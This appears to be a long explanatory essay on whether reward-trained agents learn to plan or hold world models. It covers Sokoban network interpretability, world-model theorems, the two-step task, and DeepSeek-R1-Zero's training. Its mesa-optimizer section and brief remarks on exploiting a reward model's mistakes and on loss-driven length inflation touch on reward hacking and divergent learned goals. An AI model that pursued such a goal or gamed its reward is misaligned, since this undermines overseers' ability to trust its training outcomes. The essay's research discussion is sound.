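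One of those uses is to choose between routes. On each square, the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another. If "down" starts slightly stronger than "right", it weakens "right", which then suppresses "down" less, and soon only "down" remains active. In the example with two equally good routes, removing the weights between the two channels left both routes active. The plan for the box then feeds into the agent's channels, which add a path from the agent to the box, and a final set of channels selects the next move.

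These weights contain part of a transition model. The weights for "box right" move a value one square to the right, where a push would put the box, and the negative values at walls mark impossible pushes. Nobody trained the network to predict either. The weights cover only the path of a box and the obstacles to it, and Taufeeque and colleagues don't claim to have found weights that predict a complete future board. This doesn't settle whether the agent is model-based.

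### A 40-by-40 board

If this account is correct, we should be able to predict how the network fails and fix the failure. The DRC trained only on boards of 10 by 10 squares, including the outer wall. Its last layers accept only that size, but in 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues showed that a small probe could replace them and read the next move from the network's memory. With this change, the network solved some much larger levels but failed on others that looked simple. It could solve a zigzag corridor on boards up to 15 by 15 but not on larger ones, no matter how long it had to think.

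The 2025 study by Taufeeque and colleagues explains why. On a 40-by-40 board, the values in the path channels faded after 10 to 15 squares, so the two ends of a long route never met. Multiplying the weights that update the memory by 1.2 kept the values strong for longer. Without any further training, the network then solved the 40-by-40 level, and zigzags up to 25 by 25. Too large a factor made the plans unstable. (The main text gives the successful factor for the 40-by-40 level as 1.4, but the appendix gives 1.2 and shows the plan stuck in a loop at 1.4.)

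This is some of the best evidence for their account, because they based the change on what they believed the weights were doing. If the network had memorized rules of thumb for small boards, there would be no obvious reason why increasing some of its weights by 20 percent would let it solve a board 16 times as large.

The procedure also doesn't seem to be an accident of one training run. Four more DRCs, trained from different random starting weights, had similar path channels and similar weights for extending paths. Most of them also had the mutual suppression between directions. In the original network, that suppression had formed after 19 million steps, less than 1 percent of training. Most of the benefit from extra time had appeared by 70 million steps, which is consistent with the benefit depending on the planning procedure.

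The account doesn't yet explain how the agent decides to switch from one box to another, which it sometimes does to save steps. It also doesn't explain why moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can change the chosen plan.

### Is the DRC a mesa-optimizer?

Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" in 2019 for a learned system that pursues a goal by searching among options. They worried that its goal might differ from the one its designers trained it for. Taufeeque and colleagues claim that the DRC proves such systems exist. They argue that the values in its path channels estimate how good a route is. Targets raise these values, obstacles lower them, the changes spread along the path, and the network generally follows the route with the highest values.

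The training reward includes a penalty of 0.1 for each step, which favors shorter routes, but the values in the path channels don't depend on route length. The network usually picks short routes only because their two ends meet sooner.

Taufeeque and colleagues wrote two unfinished routes into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other seven. When both were two squares short of the target, the network chose the longer route because it happened to arrive with higher values, even though its six extra pushes would reduce the reward by 0.6. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter one was still two short, the network chose the shorter one.

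The claim depends on how strictly we define search and goals. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes, and choosing the one with the highest value. They concluded at the time, with low confidence, that the DRC does not search in this sense. They found no sign of plans competing at the same time and couldn't decode a value for each plan. How much extra thinking time helped on a level was also unrelated to how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

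The later work answers the first of these objections, since two routes can be active at once until one suppresses the other. It only partly answers the second, because a value that rises when a route connects to a target and falls when the route hits a wall may indicate little more than whether the route is possible. Hubinger and colleagues' original definition of a mesa-optimizer requires an explicitly represented objective, and it is debatable whether these values amount to one. The DRC seems to be a mesa-optimizer under a broader definition, but it may not meet this strict one.

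The mismatch with the training reward also looks more like a shortcut than a separate goal. The test relied on a memory state that the researchers had written. In normal play, preferring the first route to connect nearly always gives the same result as preferring the shortest, and the researchers call the difference benign.

### Other networks and another game

Bush and colleagues tested whether their findings extend to several other networks. A DRC with nine layers and one tick per move is an ordinary recurrent convolutional network. After 100 million steps of training, it solved 94.2 percent of new levels, and five idle steps let it solve a further 5.3 percent of medium ones. They could also decode and change its plans, so planning does not require repeated ticks. A DRC with one layer and nine ticks solved 84.9 percent and gained only 0.8 percent from the idle steps.

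They also trained a ResNet with 24 blocks of layers and no memory, which has to complete any planning in a single pass. The probes for box movements became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and those for the agent's movements up to about the sixteenth. This suggests that the ResNet, too, plans the boxes' movements before the agent's. The evidence is thinner than for the DRC. The network had a complete plan by the tenth block in only two of four example levels. The interventions required patterns four times as strong, and they worked very well at the first block even though the probes were less accurate there.

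The ResNet result shows that a network can form plans without recurrence, but the objection about layout still applies, because a ResNet is also convolutional and this one kept a separate set of numbers for every square. None of these experiments found planning in a network without a built-in map of the board. In 2024, Jenner and colleagues reported signs of look-ahead in a chess network with a different design, but it had learned from games played with tree search, so its training wasn't purely model-free.

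Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC on Mini PacMan, in which the player eats food in a maze while ghosts give chase. They call the results very preliminary. The probe for the agent's future path that had worked in Sokoban found little. After some experimentation, they could partly decode which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps. The decoded paths were mostly connected and often led to something valuable, such as a pill that makes the ghosts edible. They suggest that the agent plans only as far as its next objective, which would make sense in a game where the ghosts keep moving. But the decoding scores were fairly low and they ran no interventions, so the results only hint at planning.

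### A rediscovery by AI agents

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, October 2026) provides a partial check on the Sokoban findings. Du and Chung gave a team of AI agents a trained Sokoban player and asked them whether it forms internal plans and how these guide its behaviour. The agents had no web access and did not receive the original study's results. Du and Chung had divided those results into 11 findings, and the agents recovered an average of 8.33 of them over three runs. They did best at finding plans with probes and less well at changing those plans, and they did not discover the two-way search.

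This adds less new evidence than it might seem, because it covers the same puzzle and the same kind of network, and Chung was also an author of the original study. The AI agents used language models that appeared more than a year after that study became public, so the models may have learned about it in training. Prior exposure can't fully explain the agents' results, because other research systems built on the same models recovered only 6 to 19 percent of the findings. The agents didn't find the two-way search, but that isn't strong evidence against it, because Taufeeque and colleagues had already identified the weights that carry it out.

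## Has such an agent learned a model after all?

The Sokoban network's weights encode where a pushed box will go, even though nobody trained the network to predict this. This suggests an objection to the claim that model-free learning is enough for thinking. Such training may succeed only when it produces a model, in which case the algorithm is model-free but the agent is not.

The strength of this objection depends on what counts as a model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term "world model" for learned simulators, video generators and much else, and that one can view even a policy as implicitly containing a model. By that standard, the objection is true of every agent and therefore uninteresting. It is more interesting if having a model means holding enough information to predict what the agent's actions will do.

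### A theorem about general agents

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that some agents, whatever their design and training, must hold a model, meaning an estimate, with limited error, of the probability of each next state after each action. This definition is stricter than the one in a 1970 theorem by Conant and Ashby, which people often cite as proof that every good controller must be a model of what it controls. Richens and colleagues point out that the "model" in that theorem may be a policy that takes the same action in every state.

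The new theorem covers agents that accept goals as input, such as "go to the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher". A goal can also offer alternatives ("do this or that"), and its depth is the number of steps in it. On every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. The environment must have a finite number of states, all reachable from one another, and its rules must not change. The agent must see the whole state and never choose at random.

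Suppose a gate opens 30 percent of the time when the agent pushes it, and we want to find this number just by watching the agent's choices. We give the agent a goal it can achieve in either of two ways: the gate opens at most r times in ten pushes, or it opens more than r times. The agent has to commit to one with its first move, going left for the first and right for the second.

If r is 2, the first alternative has a 38 percent chance of success, so a perfect agent goes right. If r is 3, the chance is 65 percent, so it goes left. The switch tells us that the gate opens between about 26 and 36 percent of the time, and goals with more pushes would narrow the range. An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise. If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

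|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an event with a probability of 0.5, a perfect agent at depth 51 gives an estimate within 0.1. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate gives the same guarantee at depth 501. Even a fairly incompetent agent must therefore hold an accurate model if its success rate stays above a fixed fraction of the best possible on very long goals. But for a rare event with a true probability of 0.01, the error at depth 51 can reach 0.02 even for a perfect agent, so the agent might treat the event as impossible.

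The theorem does not apply to agents that care only about the next state, and a second proof shows why. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely. It makes the same choice whether the chances are 0.9 and 0.2 or 0.51 and 0.50, so its choices don't usefully narrow down any single probability.

Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of their method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely on some goals at every depth, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This suggests that the agent doesn't have to be competent at every goal for the result to hold, at least in a small environment.

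### Holding information and using it

The paper was originally titled *General agents need world models*, but "contain" is a better word than "need" because the theorem shows only that someone could work out a model from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues say it doesn't show whether the agent uses a model to plan. In principle, a gigantic table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem. The table would contain all the information needed to simulate the environment, even though it wouldn't make any predictions.

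They nevertheless conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, and that this removes a key motivation for model-free methods. They contrast this with the roboticist Rodney Brooks's view that the world is its own best model. They are right that there is no model-free path if "model-free" describes the finished agent. But the theorem applies regardless of the training method, so reward alone might still produce the necessary knowledge. The theorem also doesn't show that building an explicit model would be easier.

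Most of the agents in the experiments on thinking also have one reward function and no way to receive a new goal. For such agents, *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) calculates how much information an optimal policy provides about the environment. If all possible environments are considered equally likely at first, learning the optimal policy provides exactly n log₂ m bits, where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions. This is the information needed to name one action for each state.

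With 20 states and 5 actions, the policy provides about 46 bits. Describing the environment takes 1,900 separate probabilities, so that is about a fortieth of a bit for each. An agent can therefore be perfect at one task even though its policy contains very little information about how the world works. The Sokoban network falls somewhere between these cases. It has only one reward function, but the walls and targets change from level to level, which is a little like receiving new goals. This variety may partly explain why it learned general knowledge about pushing boxes.

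### Replies and extensions

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that no real agent is competent at everything. They prove that if an imperfect agent chooses its actions from the current state and goal alone, then for any δ below 1 there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, on which it misses the required success rate. Small weaknesses add up, so an agent that does 95 percent as well as possible on one step would fall below half the best possible success rate after 14 such steps in a row.

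This makes a guarantee about the whole environment less useful, but it doesn't refute the original theorem, which requires competence only up to a chosen depth and whose proof uses only a small set of goals. Lu and colleagues test one transition at a time rather than the whole environment. For a transition probability of 0.5, with n = 50 and δ = 0.05, they bound the error at about 0.025, while the original formula gives 0.10. They also prove that a model built from the agent's behaviour must contain some error outside the transitions that pass the test.

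Their approach suits tasks that depend on a few crucial steps, such as logging in to a website. However, the test takes the true probability as an input and checks whether that probability lies in the range implied by the agent's choices. It can therefore confirm that an agent understands part of the world only if the tester already knows the relevant probabilities.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided that δ is below one half, and shows that much simpler goals are enough. In the gate example, we could ask the agent to choose between having the gate open once and having it stay shut several times in a row. Staying shut three times has a 34 percent chance, so a perfect agent prefers that to the 30 percent chance of opening once. Staying shut four times has a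 24 percent chance, so the agent chooses opening once instead. From these two choices alone, we can infer that the gate's probability of opening is between about 28 and 32 percent.

The theorem holds even when the agent can't see which state it is in, because the goals have no deadline. After its first choice, the agent can wander at random until it happens to push the gate often enough, and it may succeed without knowing that it has. Cifuentes notes that a time penalty might make the result false. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an agent in a world where everything looks the same could be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav instead use repeated restarts to recover a model of what the agent will observe.

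### A reward after a surprise

Neuroscientists have faced a similar problem in working out whether people and animals use a model. A standard experiment is the two-step task, which Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) discuss a type of network that behaves like a planner in this task, even though it was trained with a model-free method.

Wang and colleagues trained a recurrent network on a series of related problems, giving it its own last action and reward as inputs. They then froze the weights and tested it on new problems. Given two slot machines that paid out at unknown rates, the frozen network tried both and gradually settled on the better one. Since its weights could no longer change, this learning had to take place in its recurrent activity. This is called meta-reinforcement learning, because slow training by reward produces a second, faster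 way of learning. They propose that the brain's prefrontal cortex works in a similar way, with the chemical messenger dopamine providing the slow training.

An earlier paper from the same group, *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), describes the two-step experiment in detail. The agent starts each trial by choosing action 1 or action 2. Action 1 leads to state X 75 percent of the time and to state Y otherwise, and action 2 does the reverse. One of the two states gives a reward 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent. The better state changes at random between episodes, but the transition probabilities stay the same.

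Suppose on the first trial the agent takes action 2, unexpectedly lands in X, and receives a reward. A simple model-free learner credits action 2 and becomes more likely to repeat it. A planner calculates that X is now 90 percent likely to be the better state, and that action 1 is the usual way to get there. It values action 1 at 0.66 and action 2 at 0.34, so it switches to action 1. The two also differ when an unusual transition brings no reward.

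| Last trial | Simple model-free learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Usual transition, reward | Repeats | Repeats |
| Unusual transition, reward | Repeats | Switches |
| Usual transition, no reward | Switches | Switches |
| Unusual transition, no reward | Switches | Repeats |

These are tendencies, since real choices also depend on earlier trials. The frozen network showed the planner's pattern, and its performance fell to chance when it no longer received the reward as an input. By the usual standard in neuroscience, model-free training had produced a model-based agent. The 2016 paper acknowledges other possible explanations.

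### Habits that look like plans

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, had already described some of these explanations. One of their simulated agents treats the last trial as a cue. It learns separate values for its two actions after each combination of state and outcome, so it ends up with rules such as "after a reward in X, take action 1". This rule gives the right choice after the unusual transition, but the agent has learned only that action 1 tends to be rewarded after a reward in X, not that action 1 usually leads to X.

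A second agent keeps a running estimate of which state is currently better, has a fixed rule for each case, and also looks very much like a planner. The first agent closely fits Ashton and Franklin's view that a model-free policy simply looks up its actions. The second has to combine evidence over several trials, but it still doesn't predict where its actions lead.

Even the simple learner in the table can appear to plan in some versions of the task. When it already favours the better action, that action tends to be rewarded after a usual transition and unrewarded after an unusual one. The learner often repeats the action because it already valued it highly, but this looks like planning in the standard analysis. Akam and colleagues confirm that a correction to the analysis solves this problem, but an agent that uses the last trial as a cue still looks like a planner after the correction.

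Changing the task so that planning earns more reward can also make these habits earn more. In the original version, Akam and colleagues' planner won on 55.7 percent of trials and the simple learner on 55.8 percent, so planning gained nothing. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also reports no benefit from planning in that version. In Akam and colleagues' simplified version, which has larger differences between good and bad choices, the planner won on 64.9 percent of trials and the simple learner on 59.4 percent, but both kinds of sophisticated habit also beat the simple learner. The network's version had similarly large differences and fixed transitions, so reward training could have favoured a habit just as easily as a plan.

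A better test is to change where the actions lead. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version in which the usual and unusual transitions occasionally swap. After a swap, the rule "reward in X, so take action 1" stops working, while a planner can learn the new transitions and adjust. A network trained on many such swaps might learn to track them and choose a different habit for each case. But it would then be tracking which action leads where, so it would be reasonable to say that it has a small model.

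The original two-step result shows that reward can train a network to learn in a more sophisticated way than its training algorithm does, but it isn't good evidence that the network predicts consequences. The Sokoban studies provide better evidence because researchers looked inside the network and changed its plans. Richens and colleagues warn that such interventions can be circular, since expecting an agent to respond sensibly to a changed internal state may assume that it has a model. This seems less of a problem in Sokoban, because the researchers measured whether the agent followed the altered plan and could have found that it didn't.

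### Learning to use an explicit model

Some agents have an explicit model but learn by model-free methods how to use it. *Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) gives the agent a learned model that predicts what will follow each action. Before each real move, the agent usually takes 19 imaginary steps. At each step, it tries a move in the model and decides whether to start over from the real position. Imaginary steps earn no reward, and an ordinary actor-critic algorithm trains both the imaginary and the real choices on rewards from the real game.

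In one Sokoban position, the agent simulated four sequences of moves. The third had the highest predicted return, and the agent followed it for the next five moves. After 50 million frames of training, such agents solved 94.5 percent of levels, compared with 56.7 percent for the same algorithm without the predictor. This shows that an explicit model can help a great deal, but not that a puzzle-playing agent needs one, since the DRC learned to solve nearly all ordinary levels without one.

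The designers also built some of the planning into the system. It calculates the average and best return for each line, counts how often the agent has tried each move, and gives the agent this information. The policy learns what to imagine and how to use the results, but it doesn't have to learn to keep these statistics. The agent also isn't penalized for imagining, because the designers adjusted the discount so that all 20 steps together count as one.

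Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) describe a recurrent network whose policy chooses between moving through a maze and running a rollout, an imagined path generated from that same policy and a learned predictor of the next state. The result becomes an input to the network and can change its next choice. A rollout takes time that the network could have spent moving, so the network can learn from reward when a rollout is worthwhile. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes an early version of this research as an extension of the work by Wang and colleagues.

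| System | Predictor of consequences | What chooses the imagined moves | What decides how long to think |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Explicit, learned | A search program | A budget set by people |
| Thinker | Explicit, learned | A policy trained on reward | A fixed number of steps |
| Jensen and colleagues' network | Explicit, learned | Its current policy | A policy trained on reward |
| DRC | Implicit, at least in part | The network's own activity | Fixed ticks, plus any moves the agent wastes |

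Rollouts are close to thought actions in Hanna and Corrado's sense, but here a trained predictor supplies what the agent learns from thinking. These systems show that model-free learning can control the use of a model, but they can't show that it would have produced the model by itself.

### Does pretraining supply the model?

The objection takes a different form for language models. Before any reward training, they learn to predict an enormous amount of text, including worked solutions, computer code and descriptions of what people did and what happened next. Predicting the line after "subtract 3 from both sides" requires some knowledge of what subtraction does to an equation. If this knowledge amounts to a model, the later reward training only teaches the network to use a model it already learned by prediction.

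Richens and colleagues think their theorem supports the idea that implicit world models explain some of the unexpected abilities of large pretrained models. Training on many tasks could force a network to learn how the world works, and this knowledge could help with tasks outside its training. They also cite a 2022 study by Li and colleagues, which found that a network trained only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello had an internal representation of the board. On this view, a language model that learns to reason by being trained on reward is a poor example of learning without a world model. It resembles Thinker, except that the predictor and the policy are the same network.

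But Richens and colleagues' definition of a world model requires predicting what a move will do to a board, not just representing the board. Their theorem also applies only to agents that succeed at a wide range of goals, which ordinary text prediction doesn't guarantee. And because most of the text describes other people's actions, a language model might predict how a typical author would continue a solution without being able to tell whether its own unusual step will work. What looks like a model could also be a large collection of sophisticated habits, like those of Akam and colleagues' agents.

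Two small networks, the DRC and the tree-searching transformer of Yang and colleagues, had no pretraining, so reward training can produce planning or search without a predictive stage. However, both had designs that suited their tasks, and neither had to learn mathematics or a language.

Pretraining probably gives a language model a good deal of knowledge about consequences, though how complete or usable that knowledge is remains uncertain. The reward stage is still model-free, but crediting it alone with the finished ability would be misleading. Hanna and Corrado's theory is compatible with this because it doesn't specify where the initial policy came from. Researchers can measure how much the ability depends on the base model by giving different models the same reward training.

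### What an explicit model makes easier

An explicit model is much easier to inspect than an implicit one. Thinker's predictor produces pictures of future positions, so a person can see the agent's plan before it moves and compare the predictions with what happens. With an implicit model, researchers have to find the relevant activity first, as they did in Sokoban, or infer the model from behaviour.

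Inferring an agent's model from its behaviour can take many questions. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has up to 2,000 transition probabilities, so asking 50 questions about each would take 100,000 questions. The method also requires an agent that accepts new goals, so it can't be used on the DRC. Richens and colleagues hope that people could one day extract models from capable agents and use them to check whether plans are safe. But their method assumes that the agent is competent, and it recovers the environment's real dynamics. To recover what the agent expects, including its mistakes, we would have to assume instead that it acts almost optimally according to its own model.

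An explicit model also makes it easier to reuse knowledge for a new goal. If the reward changes, a planner can search the same model again, as the rat with a model did when the best box in the maze lost its value. An implicit model may contain the same information, but in a form that helps only with the original goal. The Sokoban network's path channels grow routes between boxes and targets, but nobody has shown that the network could use them to keep boxes away from targets without further training.

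A change in the environment itself is harder for both. Suppose a machine's temperature and the reading on its gauge always change together. An agent can reach any goal involving them without knowing which one drives the other, but that knowledge matters if somebody disconnects the gauge. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals, so even a perfect predictor of the old environment might not be enough.

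When an explicit model makes a wrong prediction, engineers can retrain it on the cases it got wrong, and a search program will use the new predictions straight away. A learned policy such as Thinker's may need more practice, because it adapted to the old predictor. Correcting an implicit model usually means retraining the whole network on cases that expose the mistake, which may also change other behaviour. Researchers extended the Sokoban network's planning to larger boards by adjusting certain weights, but only after they had worked out what those weights did.

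## What happened when language models were rewarded only for right answers?

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported rewarding a very large base model for right answers and correct formatting, without first training it on sample solutions. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, wrote much longer working and solved far more problems than the base model. Other researchers have since found that the base model already had some of the habits R1-Zero became known for, and that a flaw in a common training formula can lengthen answers without improving them. These findings weaken some of the claims about R1-Zero, but they don't explain away its gain in accuracy.

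### A base model, a template and two rewards

DeepSeek described the experiment in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and Nature published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained to predict 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Companies usually train a base model on sample answers before reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek skipped that stage because its researchers suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried.

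Each question went into a short template describing an assistant that "first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind" and then answers, with separate markers around the two parts. The model therefore didn't have to discover the idea of thinking first, but the template didn't specify how to think or for how long.

The reward had two equally weighted parts. The first was for a correct answer, which a program checked by comparing it with a reference or, for code, by running a set of tests. The second was for putting the reasoning between the markers. This makes the markers ordinary actions and the text between them thought actions. The format reward presumably didn't depend on how much the model wrote between the markers, so the model could reason at any length.

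### Comparing answers to the same question

The training algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a descendant of REINFORCE. A second network usually supplies the baseline. For a language model, this network would be about as large as the policy and would have to predict from a half-written solution whether the final answer will be right. *DeepSeek-R1* points out that this is especially hard with long reasoning, because the model may later contradict what it has written.

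GRPO instead samples several answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline. The advantage of answer i, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice. Leaving the format reward aside, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the two right answers more likely and those of the six wrong answers less likely. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the question.

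GRPO also limits how far each update can go. It maximizes the group's average of

min( ρᵢ · Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ ) − β · D,

where ρᵢ is the answer's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. Clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio far beyond 1 in the favoured direction. D measures how far the policy has moved from a reference copy. DeepSeek set β to only 0.001 and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps, so the policy could still change a great deal over the whole run.

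This is a crude way to assign credit. If a right answer includes a pointless detour, the detour gets the same advantage as the step that solved the problem. Useful steps are reinforced more than detours only because they appear in right answers more often, over a very large number of samples. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question and used 32 questions per training step, for 10,400 steps. The run took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs and would have cost about $202,000 at rental prices, not counting the base model.

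The reward also wasn't discounted, so thinking didn't lower it until the response reached its maximum length. Therefore, Hanna and Corrado's proof that an optimal policy never thinks doesn't apply to R1-Zero.

### Longer answers and an "aha moment"

DeepSeek tracked progress with the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students. The model's accuracy on the 2024 exam rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, well above the average human entrant's. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each question raised it to 86.7 percent. Some of these questions might have been in the pretraining text in reworded form, which DeepSeek's filters couldn't catch. But R1, the company's next model, solved 75 percent of the 2025 exam, which took place after its training, so memorization is unlikely to explain much of the improvement.

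Over the same period, R1-Zero's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that length and accuracy both jumped as a result. The new limit allowed longer responses without requiring them, but it was still an outside change, so the paper's claim that the growth came only from the model's own adaptation is too strong.

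The "aha moment" occurred while a partly trained version of the model was solving √(a − √(a + x)) = x. After squaring twice, it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the beginning. In the published excerpt, the algebra after this remark is nearly the same as before it, so the excerpt shows the model starting to recheck its work but not finding a new idea.

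DeepSeek also counted ten words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check". The count rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. DeepSeek treats this as a distinct change in how the model reasons. However, longer responses can contain more of these words, and the surge in "wait" came around when DeepSeek doubled the length limit.

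Peer review at Nature led DeepSeek to tone down descriptions that made the model sound human, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Science News reports in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that one reviewer, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, considers conclusions about the model's inner workings premature.

### Reflection before any reward

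The base model for R1-Zero already showed aha moments before reward training. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave this model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, 500 mathematics questions in R1-Zero's template. It wrote things like "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking", and sometimes went back to check a problem's conditions. The researchers counted such cases by combining a phrase search with another language model's judgement, since each method alone produced false alarms. R1-Zero reflected more often than the base model, so reward training seems to have strengthened an existing behaviour. This fits Hanna and Corrado's view that thinking depends on policy initialization.

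The base model's habit probably came from its pretraining text. DeepSeek says this text included a lot of mathematical reasoning and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. To test whether such answers were necessary, DeepSeek gave the same kind of training to Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The trained model solved 22.3 percent of AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 percent for the standard instruction-trained version, so copied reasoning from OpenAI's reasoning models can't be essential. But two other small models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, made no meaningful progress on the exam and tended to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer.

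Liu and colleagues also checked whether reflection makes R1-Zero more accurate. They sampled 100 responses to each of a set of questions and compared the responses with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate. Reflection could still be useful, because the model may reflect mainly when an attempt is already going badly. They acknowledge that reflection may also help the model explore during training.

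Their results also show how a template can exaggerate the gains from reward. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model trained mainly on mathematics, averaged 33.1 percent on five tests when given the bare questions, but only 7.9 percent with R1-Zero's template. Reinforcement learning with that template raised the average to about 40 percent, but most of this gain only restored an ability that the template had disrupted.

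### A flaw in the loss

Liu and colleagues' most specific criticism is that the common form of GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. As a result, training penalizes long wrong answers less per token than short ones, and encourages short right answers more per token than long ones.

Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), removes the division by length and the division by the standard deviation:

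GRPO weight per token = (rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation × length of answer i)

Dr. GRPO weight per token = (rᵢ − mean) / constant

The constant can be the maximum response length, which is the same for every answer. The table uses the earlier question, where two of the eight answers were right, and omits the constant.

| Answer | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | +0.0173 | +0.75 |
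| Right, 1,000 tokens | +0.0017 | +0.75 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.0058 | −0.25 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.0006 | −0.25 |

Only comparisons within a column matter, since the constant sets the overall scale. Under GRPO, a model can cut the penalty on each token of a wrong answer by 90 percent if it makes the answer ten times as long, while under Dr. GRPO the penalty per token stays the same.

Dividing by the standard deviation causes a second, smaller distortion, because it gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. A question's total influence can be measured by adding up the sizes of its eight advantages, ignoring their signs. Without the division, a question that the model gets right once in eight tries has 44 percent as much influence as one it gets right four times. The division raises this to 66 percent.

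Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B. At first, responses grew longer under both as the reward increased. After progress slowed, they kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO, which also produced much shorter wrong answers. Accuracy was about the same. The early growth even with Dr. GRPO's correction suggests that longer working did help the model earn rewards.

Other researchers have found the same bias. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) traces it mainly to wrong answers, and reports that a simpler training method also produced longer outputs when it learned from both right and wrong answers. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) used the corrected loss to repeat an experiment on learning from only right or only wrong answers, and found the same trends in accuracy.

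It is unclear how much this bias affected R1-Zero. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't divide by length, and Liu and colleagues ran their training experiments on much smaller models. They found that R1-Zero's right answers averaged 4,965 characters, compared with 621 for the base model. The bias should directly make right answers shorter, so it doesn't easily explain an eightfold increase. It could have lengthened them indirectly, if a habit of writing long wrong answers carried over to right ones. R1-Zero also solved harder problems, which need more working.

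### Step rewards and tree search

DeepSeek tried two ways of giving the model more guidance. The first was a process reward model, a network that scores each step of a solution. DeepSeek found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct. Automatic labels weren't reliable enough, and human labels were too expensive to collect at scale. The model could also learn to exploit the scoring network's mistakes. The network was useful for ranking finished answers, but its benefits in training didn't justify the extra computation.

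The second was Monte Carlo tree search, as in AlphaGo. DeepSeek had the model divide its answers into parts, used a value network to guide a search over possible continuations, and trained both the model and the value network on the solutions the search found. There are vastly more ways to continue a text than a game of chess, so DeepSeek capped the number of continuations from each point, but the search then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The value network was also difficult to train, for much the same reason that DeepSeek had preferred GRPO.

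R1-Zero didn't need either method, but DeepSeek says these failures don't prove that the methods can't produce good reasoning models. It also found that search could improve answers after training if a good value network was already available.

### R1 had examples to copy

People often cite DeepSeek-R1 as a model that learned to reason from reward alone, but that description fits only R1-Zero. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages:

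1. It trained the base model on thousands of worked solutions. R1-Zero had written the original reasoning, which people and another language model then put into a more natural style.
2. It applied reinforcement learning as before, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. It carried out more supervised training on about 800,000 examples, including about 600,000 of reasoning.
4. It finished with reinforcement learning on a wider range of tasks, and in the last 400 steps added rewards from networks that predict which answers people prefer.

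The training stages between R1-Zero and R1 made little overall difference to the AIME score, which fell from 77.9 percent to 59.0 percent after the first round of supervised training and ended at 79.8 percent. R1 did much better than R1-Zero at following instructions and in programming contests, where the rating rose from 1,444 to 2,029.

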